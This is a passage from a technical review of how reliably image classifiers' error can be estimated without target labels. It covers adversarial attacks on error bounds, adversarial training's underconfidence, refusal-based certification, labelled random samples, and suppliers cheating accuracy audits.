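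| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 25.59 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 13.54 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training cut the damage from more than 43 points to less than 5. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained model's calibration error was larger with no attack than the ordinary model's was under the worst attack.

The reason is that adversarial training makes models underconfident. Ledda and colleagues derive this for two classes. If z is the true probability of a class and β is the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's probability, the best adversarially trained model gives that class a probability of

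z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.90 and β = 0.20, this is 0.74. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between model and attacker, but almost all of the 23 models tested were underconfident.

This underconfidence can distort an error estimate more than an attack does. One CIFAR-10 model had a true error of about 8%, but estimating its error as one minus its average confidence would have given about 40%. An overconfidence attack would have lowered that estimate to about 32%, and an underconfidence attack would have raised it to about 47%. The estimate is fairly stable under attack, but far too high in all three cases. Recalibrating the model on source data could correct much of the overestimate, but raising its confidences might also let an attacker change them more.

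Underconfidence attacks on the other robust models raised the estimate by 5 to 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 14 on ImageNet, excluding one model for which gradient attacks are unreliable. Models that resisted attacks on their predictions did not always resist attacks on their confidence. Ledda and colleagues repeated their earlier test, in which they perturbed only the unfamiliar images in a mixed set. For one robust model, the probability that an unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a familiar one fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the model was usually more certain about images of things it had never learned.

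### Refusing to certify

A system can also decline to give an answer when it cannot justify one. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It must either reject the target data or accept them and produce a classifier with a guaranteed limit on its target error. The guarantee holds for any target distribution, including one chosen by an attacker. In the standard version, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out and then improves, an accepted classifier h satisfies

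errₜ(h) ≤ λ + opt + ε

Here opt is the lowest source error of any classifier in a chosen class F, and λ is the lowest combined source and target error of any single classifier in F, as in the older divergence-based bounds. The symbol ε here means a small tolerance, not the perturbation budget. The algorithm must also accept whenever source and target inputs have the same distribution. Either requirement may fail with a small probability that the user sets.

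Stavropoulos removes the opt term by using a different measure, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = max over f in F of [ Dₜ(h, f) − errₛ(f) ]

The measure is large if some classifier fits the source labels well but often disagrees with h on the target. Detectron searches for much the same kind of classifier. Computing the measure requires source labels but no target labels.

The new guarantee follows in two steps. Let f be the classifier whose combined error is λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too, so

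errₜ(h) ≤ Dₜ(h, f) + errₜ(f)

By definition, Dₜ(h, f) is at most SMAE(h) + errₛ(f). Substituting this gives

errₜ(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + errₛ(f) + errₜ(f) = SMAE(h) + λ

An algorithm that accepts only when SMAE(h) is at most ε therefore guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε. With opt at 5%, λ at 12% and ε at 1%, the limit falls from 18% to 13%.

An attacker can make λ large by perturbing the images so that no classifier in F is right on both the source images and the perturbed ones. The algorithm may then accept a classifier with a high error without breaking its guarantee. Nobody can check λ or the assumption about the critic without target labels, but λ, unlike that assumption, is an explicit term in the limit.

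The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Stavropoulos proves a lower bound on it for halfspaces, which divide the inputs into two classes with a flat boundary, when the d input values of the training data follow a Gaussian distribution. In a model of computation that covers gradient descent and many other common methods, the computation required grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. With 100 input values, a tolerance of 0.1 and a constant of one in the exponent, that is 10²⁰. Current theory is far from covering deep networks on photographs.

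Some algorithms refuse individual inputs instead of the whole dataset. Detectron is based on PQ learning, a theory in which the share of source inputs refused plus the error on target inputs is guaranteed to stay below a chosen level, whatever the target distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues note that the original algorithm requires two classes, labels without noise and a perfect optimiser. An attacker who wants the system withdrawn could also exploit refusal by making the target data look unfamiliar.

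### Perturbations as a tool for the evaluator

An evaluator can also perturb images, as *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* does to estimate accuracy without source data. The method adapts a copy of the model to the target images and estimates the error from how often the copy and the original disagree. Because the copy also makes mistakes, the method first searches near each image for the perturbation that most changes the copy's output. An image near the copy's decision boundary easily changes class, which adds a disagreement where the copy's answer was uncertain.

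The size of the evaluator's perturbation depends on the copy's uncertainty and on how far the target differs from the source. This suits ordinary shifts, where uncertain predictions are often wrong. But if an attacker pushes images deep into the wrong class, far from the decision boundary, the evaluator's perturbation may no longer change their predicted class.

Perturbations can also show whether a model has been fitted too closely to its test data. The error bound starts from the source error, which would be too low if researchers had repeatedly tuned the model to the same held-out images. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) alter correctly classified test images to cause mistakes, then weight each mistake to correct for how much more common the alterations have made that misclassified image. If alterations make a misclassified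 image three times as common, each copy counts as a third of a mistake.

When the model and the test images are independent, this weighted error and the ordinary test error are equal on average. A large difference suggests overfitting. Werpachowski and colleagues shifted ImageNet images horizontally or vertically to test the networks VGG16 and ResNet-50. They detected overfitting to the training images but none to the test images. The method needs labels for the test images, so it can check the source error but cannot replace missing target labels.

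### Labelling a random sample

The most reliable check is to label a random sample of the images that the model actually received. The share of mistakes in the sample, p, is an unbiased estimate of the true target error, and with n labels its approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The interval is widest when p is one half, where 400 labels give ±4.9 percentage points. Four times as many labels would halve it. The size of the perturbation, the attack fraction and the attacker's knowledge of the model do not appear in the formula, because the estimate comes from counting mistakes in the sample instead of inferring them from the model's outputs.

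When Marchant and colleagues altered half of the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, the true error was 35.7%, but the original error bound was 20.2%. A labelled sample of 400 would contain about 143 mistakes, which gives an interval of 31% to 40% for the true error, clearly above the bound. When they altered a quarter of the photographs, the error was 21.9% and the bound was 18.7%. The interval would then be about ±4 points, so 400 labels could easily fail to show that the bound was too low.

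The sample of images to be labelled must be random, and the attacker must not know in advance which images it will contain. A supplier who chose the images could leave them unaltered. The labels must also be accurate. Labels from another neural network, rather than from human experts, might repeat the model's mistakes, and the sample would then understate the error.

The same labels can also help identify which predictions to distrust. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of a labelled target sample to train an audit model that predicts when the original model is wrong. They use the rest to choose a threshold for prediction sets, which list every class that is plausible for an image. At a 90% level, the set contains the correct class for at least 90% of new images on average, whatever the shift,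 provided the labelled and new images come from the same distribution.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so if an attacker altered a tenth of them, the sets could miss the correct class on every altered image and still meet it. The audit model may reduce this risk by enlarging the sets where the original model tends to fail. But if the attacker changes methods after the defender has labelled the sample, the new images no longer come from the same distribution, and the defender has to draw and label a new sample.

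## What does a worst-case test say about ordinary shifts?

An attacker can push a model's true target error well above its error bound. To conclude from this that the bound is unreliable in ordinary use, one has to accept three premises:

1. No method can bound the target error without an assumption about the target.
2. For Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, small changes to the inputs can make that assumption false.
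3. A method that fails under attack is likely to fail in ordinary use too.

Everyone in this debate accepts that estimating error under distribution shift requires an assumption, and the experiments show that assumption failing under attack. They disagree about whether this predicts failure in ordinary use.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose a model trained on daytime photographs now receives photographs taken at night. Let y₁ and y₂ be two labelling functions that agree on every daytime photograph. On every night photograph, y₁ gives the class that the model predicts and y₂ gives a different one. Both are compatible with covariate shift, because each gives every possible image one fixed class.

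The analyst has the model, the labelled daytime photographs and the unlabelled night-time ones. These are the same whether y₁ or y₂ is the correct function, so any method must return the same number in both cases. But the true target error is 0% under y₁ and 100% under y₂. An upper bound that holds in both cases must be 100%, which is vacuous, and any estimate must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

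If only some of the target photographs were taken at night, the uncertainty is smaller. Let u be the share of the target taken at night, and let a be the share that are daytime photographs the model gets wrong. The true target error can then be anything from a to a + u. If a is 7% and u is 30%, no upper bound below 37% holds for every labelling function.

Even complete overlap between source and target does not help an analyst who cannot tell a covariate shift from a label shift. Suppose a model calls bright tissue images healthy and dark ones diseased. In the source, half the images show healthy tissue, and 90% of the healthy images and 30% of the diseased ones are bright, so the model's error is 20%. In the target, 84% of the images are bright. Without labels, these images are consistent with both a covariate shift, which would make the error 23%, and a label shift toward more healthy tissue,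 which would make it 12%.

Garg and colleagues proved in general that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine the target accuracy only if the analyst's assumptions leave exactly one possibility for p(y|x) on the target, so no single method can work for every kind of shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) uses a similar construction for training instead of evaluation. Its two candidate targets differ only in their labels, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which features a classifier should rely on. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the idea to prediction sets that must cover every class. A set that is valid under one possible target has to include classes that do not belong under the other. The guarantee still holds, but the sets become needlessly large, much as a bound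 does when it has to allow for y₂.

Rosenfeld and Garg accept all this, and add that anyone who trusts an estimate because it did well in past experiments is also assuming that whatever made it work will hold on the next shift. They prefer an explicit condition because users can work out in advance where it is likely to fail.

The proof shows that every label-free method fails on some target, so finding one for this bound isn't evidence against this bound in particular.

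### What the attack adds to the proof

The function y₂ is contrived, since it contradicts the model on every night-time photograph. Rosenfeld and Garg exclude such functions by assuming the true labels follow a reasonably simple rule. The attack by Marchant and colleagues makes the bound fail without contrived labels, because the altered photographs keep their original classes.

The labels are still simple for a person looking at the picture, but no longer for a critic that receives only the model's logits, which can be almost the same for an altered dog and a real cat. The assumption about the critic therefore depends on both how simple the labels are and how well the model represents the target images.

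### Does nature choose the data?

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that ordinary shifts are unlike attacks because nobody chooses the data to defeat a particular network. A bound that held for every possible target distribution would be vacuous, so a useful method has to leave some worst cases uncovered.

A rough calculation suggests that sensor noise will practically never reproduce an attack made of small pixel changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of equal size. An attacker who moves every value in the most harmful direction changes the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as much as random noise of the same size typically does. The chance that random noise achieves even a tenth of the attacker's change is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Networks are not linear, but for small changes they are close enough to linear for the conclusion to hold.

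However, ordinary shifts are rarely small. A new camera or a different season changes many pixels together, and by much more than 4 levels. The calculation rules out only one route to failure. For example, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* warns that when the background echoes change, a radar detector may assign high confidence to the wrong class, which is the same kind of mistake the attack produces.

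Marchant and colleagues present their attack as a stress test of how the bounds behave under harder conditions. They conclude that the assumptions behind error bounds "may not always hold in practice, as demonstrated by our adversarial experiments", and urge care in deployment. The advice is sensible, but the adversarial experiments alone cannot support the words "in practice". They show that a harmful target exists close to the real one, but not how often such targets occur. Estimating that frequency requires a sample of ordinary shifts.

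A stress test could still help in choosing between methods if those that withstand attacks also do better on ordinary shifts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among the three losses for training the critic, the even-spread loss had the most violations both with and without an attack. The averaged-logit loss had the fewest without an attack, but the complement loss had the fewest when half the images were altered. Projection Norm, the retraining method of Yu and colleagues, gave the clearest warning about strongly attacked images but was less accurate than average thresholded confidence on ordinary shifts. A stress test therefore seems able to identify a poor method, but not to reliably identify the best one.

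### Models that defeat the bound without an attacker

Domain-adversarial training produces a similar failure, even though its users want the model to work well. Its two best-known forms, DANN and CDAN, train a discriminator to tell source images from target images by their features, while training the feature layers to make the discriminator fail. Users hope that a classifier built on features common to both distributions will transfer from one to the other.

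The same training limits the critic, because a critic with a large discrepancy would also make a good discriminator. If training holds every discriminator to at most 55% accuracy, the critic's discrepancy is at most 10 points. In the running example, the bound would then be at most 23.4%, below the true target error of 25%. The true labels are not limited this way, because they depend on the image, and two images with the same features can belong to different classes.

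Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption and then observed it. The table compares domain-adversarially trained models with all the others. The last column gives the average shortfall in the domain-adversarial cases where the prediction was too low.

| Method | Coverage, other models | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Average shortfall, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.109 |
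| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 18.3% | 0.097 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 18.3% | 0.100 |
| DIS², logit critic | 98.9% | 75.0% | 0.053 |
| DIS², feature critic | 100% | 100% | none |

Coverage of 75% means the bound failed in 15 of 60 cases, while a δ of 0.01 allows fewer than one failure on average. The bound still failed less often than the other estimates, and when it failed, it missed by about half as much. Bounds from feature critics held every time, which is surprising because the training acts directly on the features. Their safety margin, measured as the average distance from the true error, shrank to 19.2 points, compared with 28.1 for the other models.

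In the replication by Marchant and colleagues, domain-adversarial models accounted for 13 violations with the averaged-logit loss and 6 with the complement loss. If the five training methods had equal shares of the 130 cases, 52 cases were domain-adversarial, and the violation rates were 25% and about 12%. The 25% rate matches the 2023 result. A better-trained critic roughly halved the rate, but it was still far above 1%.

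These failures result from a choice, though not a malicious one. In domain-adversarial training, the developer's procedure adjusts the model to the target images and suppresses the quantity that the bound relies on. An attacker who adjusts the images to the model creates the same kind of dependence between the two.

Selecting models by their estimated error could have a similar but milder effect. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues suggest using predicted accuracy in place of validation loss when refining a model. Suppose a developer compares 20 models that all have a true target error of 25%, and the estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 16% on average. Estimates for similar models on the same data tend to be wrong in the same direction, which would make the effect smaller, but a low estimate still becomes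 less trustworthy as the developer searches more thoroughly for one.

### Violation rates on natural shifts

Ordinary shifts give the most direct evidence about ordinary use, and the two main studies differ on them. At small values of δ, Marchant and colleagues found more violations than δ allows with both the averaged-logit and the complement loss, but Rosenfeld and Garg, who left out domain-adversarial models, did not. When they lowered δ from 0.01 to 0.001, coverage with logit critics rose from 98.9% to 100%, but mean absolute error also rose, from 15.0 to 17.4 points.

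If the assumption about the critic is false for a few shifts, one would expect more violations than δ allows when δ is small. Lowering δ enlarges only the sampling term, which in the running example stays below 6 points even at a δ of one in a million. If a critic's discrepancy is 10 points too small, the bound will usually still fail at a lower δ. So as δ falls, the violation rate levels off at the share of shifts with a bad critic instead of falling towards zero.

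The same pattern can also arise by chance. One violation in 130 cases is a rate of 0.8%, which is above a δ of 0.001, but at least one violation would occur about 12% of the time even if the assumption always held. At a δ of 0.01, four or more violations would occur about 4% of the time. These figures assume the cases are independent, but many of the cases share a dataset or a model.

Domain-adversarial models may account for much of the disagreement. Marchant and colleagues do not say whether their violation rates include these models. If so, the 13 violations with the averaged-logit loss are 10% of all 130 cases, enough to explain a large excess even if no ordinary model failed.

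Rosenfeld and Garg say that a share of violations significantly larger than δ would refute them, and they found no such excess among the models trained without domain-adversarial training. They also point out that, if the assumption holds, violations come from unlucky samples rather than from the shifts themselves. A simple check, which neither study reports, would be to draw new images from the same distributions for each shift on which the bound failed, then compute the bound again. The bound would keep failing on a shift for which the assumption is false, but would rarely fail again if the first sample was just unlucky.

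The experiment with 17 pairs gives some hints about where such shifts might occur. Without an attack, the even-spread loss had five violations, four of them on the four datasets whose targets contain new kinds of objects from familiar broad classes. The complement loss's only violation was also on one of these datasets, Entity13. A new kind of animal may resemble a known animal from another class, leading the model to make a confident mistake that the critic shares. With only one run per pair, these results justify testing more shifts of this kind but don't yet establish a pattern.

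### Who would attack an error estimate?

Few people have the model access, labels and control over target images that the attack on the bound requires. The attack makes the model worse while the bound barely moves, which is useful to someone who wants a model to fail without anyone noticing. It doesn't help a supplier trying to sell a model, who would do better to lower the error estimate without causing new mistakes.

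An attacker could obtain the weights if the model is public, and would know the correct labels of any images they made. Controlling enough of the data is harder. When the attacker altered an eighth of the images, the original bound failed in only 1 of 17 cases. People who send altered images to get past a filter usually care about their own images, which may be a tiny share of the total. If they alter 1% of the images, the true error rises by at most 1 point, so the error estimate has little added error to miss. The threat is more plausible where an organised opponent supplies much of a system's input, as in military surveillance. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported the work of Marchant and colleagues.

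Model suppliers have a stronger motive and better access. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied suppliers who cheat in accuracy audits. In these audits, a supplier uses cryptography to prove how a model performs on the auditor's data without revealing the model. The cryptography also ensures that customers later receive the same model. An insurer might use such a proof to show that its model for deciding claims is accurate. But the proof covers only the audit data, which is often public or shown to the supplier in advance. A dishonest supplier who knew the data could pass with over 99% accuracy using a model that was under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same distribution.

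Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the cheating. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine recent auditing schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the audits, as published, would use public data. They propose testing on data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The supplier has to commit to a model before seeing the test set, and the auditor needs fresh data for later audits.

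In such an audit, unlike in label-free estimation, the auditor has the correct labels, and the supplier alters the model rather than the test images. The motive carries over to label-free estimation, however, and someone who controls the model has no need to perturb images. Suppose a supplier's software returns one fixed list of logits for each predicted class. A logit critic could then distinguish images only by their predicted class, and if the mix of predicted classes were the same in source and target, its discrepancy would be zero however many mistakes the model made. An analyst who depends on a supplier for the model's outputs is therefore at greater risk from the supplier than from altered images.

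### The shifts that recent estimators have faced

Developers have mostly tested new estimators on shifts that nobody designed to cause harm. Li, Zhao and colleagues evaluated their method, FRAP, on ten groups of datasets, with newly collected versions of standard test sets, artificial corruptions, new kinds of objects and satellite images from other periods. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested theirs, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings across six tasks, concentrating on acquisition shifts, which arise when the imaging equipment or procedure changes. Neither evaluation describes attacked inputs.

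These are reasonable choices for a hospital that wants to know whether a model will work with another scanner. Testing in many settings gives a fairly precise average error for the kinds of shift in the collection, but no information about other kinds. Artificial corruptions are a partial exception to the use of naturally occurring data, because researchers design them but don't tailor them to a particular model.

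The gap matters more for radar, because some radar operators face opponents who try to deceive them. For those operators, the assumption that nobody chose the data with the model in mind is false. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* tests its estimators on measured echoes with varying degrees of shift, and acknowledges that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs generally do not determine the detector's true performance. The shifts it considers come from changing background echoes and operating conditions.
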